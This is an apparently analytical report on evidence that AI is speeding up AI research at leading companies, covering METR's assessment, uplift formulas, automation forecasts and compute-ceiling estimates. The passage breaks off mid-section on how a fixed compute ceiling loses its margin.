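The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. (These are geometric means.)

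In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the record as evidence that pretraining had not run out of improvements.

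The drop is even more striking because, under the standard scaling laws, loss falls by less each year if compute grows by the same factor every year.

Reinforcement learning and practice on benchmark tasks, two of the rival explanations for Anthropic's acceleration, could not have lowered the loss OpenAI measured, because OpenAI tested its models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The measurement may still be flawed if the test data include code written by AI, which now writes much of OpenAI's code. Newer models may predict such code well partly because they resemble the models that wrote it.

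The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the slow period before it. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. For the average up to early 2026 to be so low, the loss must have barely moved for much of the time after GPT-4. This could happen without any speedup from AI if the company spent those years on smaller, cheaper models and on reasoning, and its loss would then drop quickly once it went back to large pretraining runs.

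The record also doesn't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, and METR has made no finding about OpenAI's compute like the one it made about Anthropic's. A loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving seven times as fast. As with index points, equal changes may not be equal improvements, so a reduction of 0.01 may matter more or less at a loss of 0.8 than at 0.9. The record makes it more likely that progress has sped up at a second company, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

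### How much of the acceleration is AI's doing

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, then without AI it would be only 1.2 times as fast, because AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase from 1 to 2. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same 80% share, that factor would be about 1.2 if progress were 1.3 times as fast as it was, and about 2.1 if it were 3 times as fast.

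The 80% figure is a subjective judgment with, in METR's words, substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. The public evidence for the figure is mostly what researchers told METR. One said that some experiments never used to get done because coding each one took a day or two, and that AI has made it worthwhile to try many more. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, two mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the staff began to grow faster or the new hires were unusually good.

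AI is not a convincing main cause of the start of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in Mythos Preview to human research. Todd also thought AI was still helping researchers too little to explain Mythos.

By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from almost none in March. Help on this scale may well have a visible effect on progress. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". So far, then, the gain comes mainly from people getting more done with AI.

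If other factors caused much of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI causes most of it now, AI's contribution must have grown a great deal during 2026, yet METR's main analysis fits the whole period with one steady rate. Either the other factors faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the pace kept rising during 2026 and the data are too sparse to show it. The second is dprkay's guess. The first is also plausible, because a new training method brings its largest gains early and faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, similarly thinks that the pace picked up for a mix of reasons and that AI is probably most of the reason it has stayed high.

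AI therefore seems more likely than not to be the largest cause of Anthropic's present acceleration. But the public evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 80%, and an outsider could reasonably put the share at half.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has committed in advance to a definition of dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarizes it, acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI automating that work, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

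In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

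Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that private version. METR thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. This is a fair criticism. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public sentence would have misled a reader who took it to mean that the threshold was some way off.

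By November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position, stating in the filing for its planned stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues, based on METR's assessment, that Anthropic has already met it.

On METR's central estimates, Cotra is probably right. Progress is about twice as fast, and AI is plausibly the main reason. AI's contribution of about 1.7 times meets the second condition if AI only has to be the main cause, but not if it has to account for the entire doubling. The word "plausibly" favors the looser reading.

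The 1.9 figure also depends on the baseline. METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, according to Brinsa, so a comparison with its fastest earlier period would give a lower figure. But AI may already have been helping a little in 2025, and removing that help would lower the baseline and make the acceleration larger.

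Because the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, the answer also depends on how sure Anthropic has to be. If its best estimate is enough, the threshold is met or very nearly met. If Anthropic has to be confident that progress has doubled, it could keep saying "not yet" for some time after it has.

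## How much must researchers speed up for AI progress to double?

Researchers have to become much more than twice as fast for AI progress to double, partly because their experiments still have to wait for chips. If everyone at Ines's company worked four times as fast, they could choose their experiments more carefully and get more out of the results, but they probably wouldn't learn four times as much. Part of each new model's improvement also comes from training it with more compute, and faster research wouldn't make the company's next data center open any sooner.

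### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April 2026, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for the first of these limits:

software progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute factor)^0.45

Software progress here means how fast software efficiency grows compared with how fast it would grow without AI. The compute factor is how many times more computing power researchers have for experiments than they otherwise would. Because the exponents add to 1, speeding up both researchers and their experiments by a factor of X speeds up software progress by the same factor.

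Without extra compute, the second term is 1, so the researcher uplift of 2.83 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code multiplies software progress by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling it would take an uplift of 3.52.

Researchers must speed up more to double overall AI progress than to double software progress alone. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The overall speedup multiplier is therefore two-thirds of the software multiplier plus one-third.

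| Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.83 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.52 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 2.7 times |

Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents to argue that Anthropic would not reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration until researcher uplift was about 3.5. But that threshold is for overall progress, so by Greenblatt's accounting the uplift would have to be about 5.3. Greenblatt believes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model requires an uplift of about 8.

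Anthropic estimated in April that doubling progress would take a far higher uplift, "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". That would be about 40 if the observed uplift was the 4 from its staff poll. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 makes overall progress more than five times as fast. For an uplift of 40 to only double progress, the exponent on researcher uplift would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Greenblatt suggests a more charitable reading, in which Anthropic meant that progress might double when the uplift reported in its survey, a loose measure of how people feel, reached 40.

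### From doubled progress back to researchers

Cotra worked in the other direction, starting from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Her measure of progress is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, provided that the rates are in doublings per year. If training compute grows at rate c and software efficiency at rate s, the total grows at c + s. For software alone to double the total, it has to grow k times as fast as before:

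c + k × s = 2 × (c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

If compute and software previously contributed equally to AI progress, k is 3. If software contributed twice as much as compute, as Greenblatt thinks, k is 2.5. Cotra also starts with a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller than METR's estimate and AI may not have caused all of it.

Nobody knows s very well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress from 2.5 to 10 times a year, some covering only pretraining and others the whole process of building a model. They also cite an estimate that the supply of chips grows 3.3 times a year. If training compute grows at that rate too, the estimates imply:

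| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Required software speedup (k) | Required researcher uplift (k²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.3 | 11 |
| 3 times | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The last column assumes, as Cotra does, that labor and experiments matter equally. Both exponents are then 0.5, so the uplift has to be the square of the software speedup. Her range of 2 to 3 for the speedup therefore requires an uplift of 4 to 9.

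According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to an order of magnitude. This uncertainty matters less here than one might expect, because k can't fall below 2 however fast software was already improving, so the uplift can't fall below 4 in this calculation. A bigger problem is that much of the measured progress may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. If so, companies get some of that gain just by training larger models. The part that depends on researchers would be smaller than s, and would have to speed up by more than k.

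### Ideas get harder to find

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The old pace of progress depended on companies adding staff and chips every year as easy ideas ran out.

Suppose a company has to double its research effort each year to keep its software improving at a steady pace, and AI then makes the software improve 2.5 times as fast for three months. In that time, the company uses up seven and a half months' worth of ideas but adds only three months' worth of staff and chips. To make up the difference of four and a half months and keep the new pace, it needs 2^(4.5/12), or about 1.3, times as much research effort. If all of that has to come from labor, the required uplift rises by a factor of 1.3², or about 1.7, from 6.25 (2.5²) to about 10.5.

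Cotra makes an allowance of this kind and gets about 10, which she calls very uncertain. Greenblatt's 5.3 leaves out this effect, which explains most of the difference between the two figures. The rest comes from slightly different assumptions about labor, compute and software.

The required uplift also keeps rising, reaching about 18 after six months and 50 after a year in the same example. It could rise faster in practice, since estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. If the old pace depended on that much growth, faster researchers alone are a poor explanation for a full year of doubled progress. This fits METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025.

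### Which of the published figures conflict?

| Figure | Source | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | Kwa, using Greenblatt's exponents | Software progress due to AI | Spring 2026 |
| Not yet 2 | Anthropic's public risk report | Overall progress due to AI | August 2026 |
| About 2 | METR | Overall progress, whatever the cause | October 2025 to October 2026 |
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | Researcher uplift | April 2026 |
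| 2.8 | Kwa | Researcher uplift from help with code alone | Spring 2026 |
| About 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | Self-reported output | March 2026 |
| About 10 | Cotra | Researcher uplift needed to explain doubled progress | Autumn 2026 |
| About 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls | Self-reported speed at own work | October 2026 |

The three figures for progress are compatible. Kwa's 1.77 for software corresponds to about 1.5 overall, which is consistent with Anthropic's report of a figure below 2. METR's figure is for later models and includes the effect of everything else that changed. The two self-reports don't conflict either, since staff were answering different questions.

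Greenblatt's 1.55 and Kwa's 2.8 do conflict, since both are estimates of researcher uplift at Anthropic from around the same time. Greenblatt called his a low-confidence guess, but he thought well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The two estimates are compatible if most of Anthropic's extra code was padding or had little value. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 already allows for some such code.

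Cotra's figure of 10 is even harder to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. Under the square-root rule Kwa used, an uplift of 10 requires the growth in code multiplied by the growth in all other work to equal 100. Even if Anthropic's code output had grown 25-fold by October, its researchers would also have to be doing four times as much planning, reading and interpreting of results. Kwa's own example of help beyond coding assumes only a 1.3-fold gain in other work, which raises the estimated uplift from 2.8 to 3.2.

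Cotra's figure is therefore probably too high for Anthropic's researchers in October. The required uplift would be lower if AI caused only part of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of it, which implies that without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. If the other causes also worked through better software, and compute and software used to contribute equally, software would have improved 1.4 times as fast as before without AI, compared with 3 times as fast with it. AI would then have sped up software progress by a factor of about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4), which requires an uplift of about 4.6 before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a much more believable figure than 10.

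### Where the exponents come from

Greenblatt's exponents are his own judgment, and he considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible too, in either order. This choice changes the answer more than anything else in the calculation:

| Exponent on researcher uplift | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 |
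| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

(The last column uses Greenblatt's division of progress between software and training compute.)

How companies divide their spending offers some evidence about the exponent for researchers. If a company spends its money well, another dollar for researchers should help about as much as another dollar for chips, and each input's exponent then equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to measure the growth of research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of about 0.33.

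The exponent for researcher uplift should be higher than that, because spending more on salaries adds people who have to coordinate, while uplift makes the same people faster. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research tenfold. So 0.55 is a reasonable choice, but the spending data give little reason to prefer it to 0.45 or 0.65. The data also lack figures for inference.

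### Can labor replace chips?

The formula also assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposite extreme and assumes that software progress depends on experimental compute and not on labor. It uses this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the calculation simple. If it is right, making researchers faster would not speed up software progress.

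A less extreme version still puts a limit on the gain. Suppose labor and chips keep Greenblatt's weights but are harder to substitute (an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1):

software progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ researcher uplift + 0.45)

In this version, an uplift of 4 multiplies software progress by 1.7, and an uplift of 10 multiplies it by almost 2. Even infinitely fast researchers could not multiply software progress by more than 2.2, or overall progress by more than about 1.8. If this version is correct, faster researchers can't be the whole explanation for a doubling of overall progress at Anthropic.

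In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, most of the AI researchers said the main constraint on going faster was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so a lot of extra thinking would not speed things up enormously.

Even when a backlog of experiments shows that more chips would help, better thinking might help too. If Ines has 100 experiments waiting, an AI that can tell her which 50 to skip is as useful as twice as many chips. AI could therefore speed up progress even if experiments were a strict bottleneck, because researchers would learn more from each chip. TasteVal found that the best model needed less than half as much compute as experts did, which suggests that this is possible, at least for small experiments with a clear score.

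The evidence on substitution is limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, which was inconclusive. Greenblatt thinks his formula is closer to the truth than a hard limit, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That counts against a limit as low as 1.8, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

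### If the company also added chips

All of these calculations assume that AI did not lead Anthropic to give its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI probably did, because each chip is more useful when researchers have more good ideas to test. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can give more chips to experiments without making its final training runs larger.

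Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as fast, Kwa's central estimate, and the company also gave them 2.5 times as much experimental compute as it otherwise would have. Greenblatt's formula then makes software progress 2.5 times as fast and overall progress twice as fast, so with that much extra compute, an uplift of 2.5 is enough to explain METR's result. Faster researchers alone would have made overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast, accounting for 44% of the increase. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

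This reconciles the figures, but the argument for it is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on data about its chips. The extra compute also has to come on top of normal growth, which Kwa puts at about threefold a year. Having 2.5 times the usual amount after one year would therefore mean increasing experimental compute 7.5-fold. Anthropic could hardly free up that much by shrinking its final training runs if it divides its chips as OpenAI did in 2024, when such runs used only 10% of R&D compute by one estimate.

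A smaller increase in experiment compute, to 1.5 times the usual amount, is easier to believe. It lowers the uplift needed to double overall progress from 5.3 to 3.8.

Kwa's example of rising compute overlooks this normal growth. Kwa calculates that if compute grew 8-fold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.52, AI R&D would be 5.1 times as fast. But at threefold growth a year, compute would normally grow 9-fold in that time, and the old pace already depended on that growth. Only the uplift would add speed, and by the same formula it would make software progress about twice as fast.

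## Does the measured speedup mean that full automation is near?

Amdahl's law gives a simple estimate of how much work AI has taken over. If AI does a fraction f of researchers' old work in no time, while people do the rest at their old speed, then

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Applied to the published figures for Anthropic, the formula gives:

| Uplift | Source | Implied share of work done by AI |
|---|---|---|
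| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 35% |
| 2.5 | Kwa's best estimate, spring 2026 | 60% |
| 4 | Staff poll, March 2026 | 75% |
| 12 | Slack polls, October 2026 | 92% |

These shares are far above Anthropic's own count of the AI R&D work that Claude "leads", which was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In the formula, Anthropic's figures would give uplifts of only 1.01 and 1.35.

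The mismatch probably arises because AI mostly helps people with work they still direct, though Anthropic may also delegate less than its models could handle.

### Why uplift can stall or jump

The formula also leaves out how hard the remaining work is. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of Ines's old work, and the last tenth is deciding which experiments are worth running. If AI never gets good at that, her uplift stays at 10 however good it becomes at everything else. The last tenth is likely to be harder than average, since companies give AI the easy work first.

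But uplift can also be low when AI is almost able to replace Ines. Suppose a model can do every part of her job but makes a serious mistake in one task out of twenty. She has to check everything, and checking takes half as long as doing the work herself, so her uplift is only 2. If the next model makes mistakes so rarely that her employer stops having its work checked, a modest improvement in reliability will have taken the company from an uplift of 2 to full automation.

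Some forecasters extrapolate uplift anyway. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how quickly "uplift − 1" doubles for coding and extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. They define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They prefer this method to extrapolating time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

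Uplift has a similar problem. In the simple formula, uplift − 1 equals f ÷ (1 − f), the ratio of AI's share of the work to people's share. If that ratio keeps doubling from 1, AI's share goes from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%, but never reaches 100%. The forecasters therefore have to choose a finite uplift that counts as automation, and the date they forecast depends on that choice.

### Speedups that compound

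The main reason to expect automation soon is that faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within a year.

A simple example shows how this could happen so fast. Suppose a company already moves at twice its old pace, and each further doubling of its speed takes as much progress as it used to make in two years. The first doubling takes one year. The company then moves at four times its old pace, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. All the doublings after the first fit into one more year.

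Now suppose each doubling of speed takes twice as much progress as the one before. Every doubling then takes a year, and after two years the company moves at eight times its old pace. That would still be extraordinary, but the doublings wouldn't come faster and faster. Both versions start from the same twofold acceleration, so we can't tell from METR's estimate which is right.

Physical limits would also slow the first version well before it ended. But METR's largely redacted finding of no obvious bottleneck supports Cotra's argument in the short run.

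### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even without more people or chips, which is different from full automation.

They assume that research effort (people and computing combined) and software efficiency had both been tripling each year, so doubling efficiency takes about a doubling of effort. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points. The feedback therefore sustains itself if a model that scores 4.5 points higher at least doubles the company's research effort, which is about 15% per point on the logarithmic scale they use. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the feedback to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research about 15% more productive.

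The measured return was lower, at about 9% per point. This figure comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the baseline because there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster when it came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be strengthening.

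Their 9% per point is probably too high as an average. Using Kwa's uplift of 2.5 instead of 4 lowers it to about 6%. Uplift also applies only to people's work, while research needs chips as well. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.5 multiplies total research effort by only about 1.7, or about 3% per point.

But an average over more than a year is weak evidence about the latest models. If uplift rose from 2 to 4 over the last five of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 14%, almost at the threshold. Nobody has published the data needed to check this. I put more weight on the conclusion that the feedback was too weak for most of this period than on any claim about how strong it is now.

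Better research judgment could strengthen the feedback, and Cunningham and colleagues left it for future work. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, using their finding that the best models' experiment efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index since December 2025. If AI directs all the experiments, the condition becomes roughly

6.5 × (γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.15 × share on experiments) > 1

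Here γ is how much more research each AI researcher does per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. With a γ of 0.25, a company that splits its research budget evenly between AI researchers and experiments gets 1.3, so its progress sustains itself. If it splits the budget evenly among AI researchers, experiments and human researchers, it gets 0.87, which is too low for self-sustaining progress.

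In this model, the feedback may become self-sustaining only once the research process runs mostly without people. A moderate speedup before that point would be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

### Forecasts of automated research

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group that wrote AI 2027. This raised the model's probability that better research judgment alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last from 51% to 88%. It also moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

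They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 88% depends on the assumptions that the recent trend continues, that it holds for experiments much larger than theirs, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments. The last assumption has very little evidence behind it, because TasteVal doesn't measure how well AI chooses problems.

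Other forecasters have given dates for automated research itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

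Extrapolations like this depend heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of 1% in March and 26% in August has AI doing half of the work in January 2027 and all of it in November 2027. If instead the ratio of AI's share to people's share keeps growing at the same rate, AI passes half in early October 2026 and 99% in April 2027. A curve that levels off at 60% would fit the two figures just as well. The second projection, the fastest, looks doubtful because METR found that as of October AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

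In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of this in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

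| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |

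### Can AI learn the work that is hard to check?

Patel's view comes partly from watching AI improve in fields where a computer can check the answer. AI research is somewhat like these fields, because a company can test an idea on a small model, see whether the gain holds on a larger one, and train its AI to predict which gains will hold.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, accepts that AI could learn this kind of prediction quickly, but separates it from a harder question: whether a better score means a better model in real use. A new training method might raise every benchmark and still make Claude worse at helping Ines plan a project. Finding that out takes real-world use, and people may disagree about the answer.

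ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's calculation to see how much this matters. If both kinds of judgment improve equally fast, AI that outperforms top experts across the board arrives in June 2027. If judgment about real value improves only a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. One assumption that nobody has measured therefore moves the date by 20 months. But even the pessimistic version leaves little more than two years, because progress elsewhere keeps compounding.

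Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the prospect of automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities.

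The tests described earlier support the view that this gap exists, but it is less clear whether the gap is growing. Hiding the scoring rule in TasteVal roughly halved efficiency for both an older and a newer model, so Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that AI improves more slowly without a clear score. If efficiency doubles every three months, halving it would set AI back by only three months. But a task with a hidden score is still much simpler than a research problem with no agreed score.

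Even if AI helps enormously with some parts of model development, the other parts may limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can at best become twice as efficient. A company could double its pace for a year through gains like these and then slow down again.

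Chip shortages and slow human review affect different things, though both are often cited as further reasons to doubt that automation is near. A shortage of chips limits how fast research can go, even if it is fully automated. If experiments take a fifth of a project's time and human work takes the rest, AI that did all the human work instantly would make the project only five times faster. A shortage of chips is therefore mainly an argument against runaway progress.

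Human review could delay automation itself if companies or governments require people to understand and approve what AI does. But a company under competitive pressure could also quickly drop review, as in Ines's case, if it decides that its models are reliable enough. In September, METR thought that even Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, so review was probably not the only thing keeping people involved.

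### How good are the forecasters?

The early forecasts of a large acceleration now look too low. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 8%.

The question is still open, since METR estimates a doubling, and only for Anthropic. But if points on the index track effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Anthropic was more than halfway to a tripling, on a logarithmic scale, about a year after the forecasts. An estimate of 8% is hard to defend today, but that doesn't mean the forecast was unreasonable, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

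Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This also seems too low compared with the factor of about 1.7 implied by METR's central estimates. But at the low end of METR's range, the speedup due to AI would be only about 1.2, and the forecast would have been right.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 at arguments for very fast progress that year, which had seemed fairly convincing. If they had been right, time horizons might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

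The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It moved partly because of faster growth in time horizons, but also because Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

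*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show which forecasters' probabilities to trust. Estimates from several methods have moved earlier, which suggests that forecasters as a group have underestimated the pace of progress. But in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That is a much higher bar than automating AI research, but the 20-year gap from 2027 is still large.

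The forecasts from November 2026 are also not fully independent of each other. Lifland and colleagues revised theirs because of METR's assessment, Mowshowitz was responding to it, and Patel cites it as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress. If METR has overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic or AI's contribution to it, several of these forecasts are probably too early.

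## What does the evidence imply for where a compute ceiling must sit?

Forecasters predict when AI research will be automated, but a compute ceiling has to be set in FLOP. Negotiators have to decide whether the ceiling can be higher than the compute used in today's largest training runs. That depends on three things nobody knows well: how large those runs are, how much more effective compute (training compute times software efficiency) full automation would take, and how quickly software efficiency is improving.

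### How large today's largest runs are

Chan and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many leading companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. The EU's AI Act does require some disclosure. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

For newer models, outsiders can estimate chip counts. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and in 2025 would have used around half of OpenAI's supply for three months. By the end of that year, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same run would have needed only about a ninth of that larger supply.

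Suppose OpenAI put a fifth of those chips on one run for three months, and they worked at 40% of their maximum speed:

350,000 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The one-fifth share is a guess, and it affects the answer more than the uncertainty about the number of chips does. A tenth of the chips would give 10²⁷, and two-fifths would give 4 × 10²⁷.

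Another method is to extend the trend in training compute, which Epoch AI finds has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6).

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Outside guesses for Claude Mythos Preview | About 10²⁷ |
| A fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁷ |
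| Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 to December 2026 | About 5 × 10²⁷ |

The largest runs to date probably used between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But a ceiling "at today's level" could mean any figure in the table, and the highest is ten times the lowest. If negotiators set the ceiling at 5 × 10²⁷ and the largest run had used only 10²⁷, they would accidentally allow a fivefold increase.

Benchmark scores are a poor way to narrow this range. Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from them when a developer discloses too little. A model that scores well because of better methods then looks as if it had used more compute, but a negotiator needs to distinguish the effects of better methods from those of more compute.

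### How fast a fixed ceiling loses its margin

Suppose, for illustration, that full automation needs ten times the effective compute of today's largest run, and that each year training compute grows 3.3-fold and software efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, so full automation is twelve months away. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows a hundredfold a year and the wait falls to six months.

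Now suppose an agreement freezes training compute at today's level. Software efficiency keeps growing, so the distance still shrinks:

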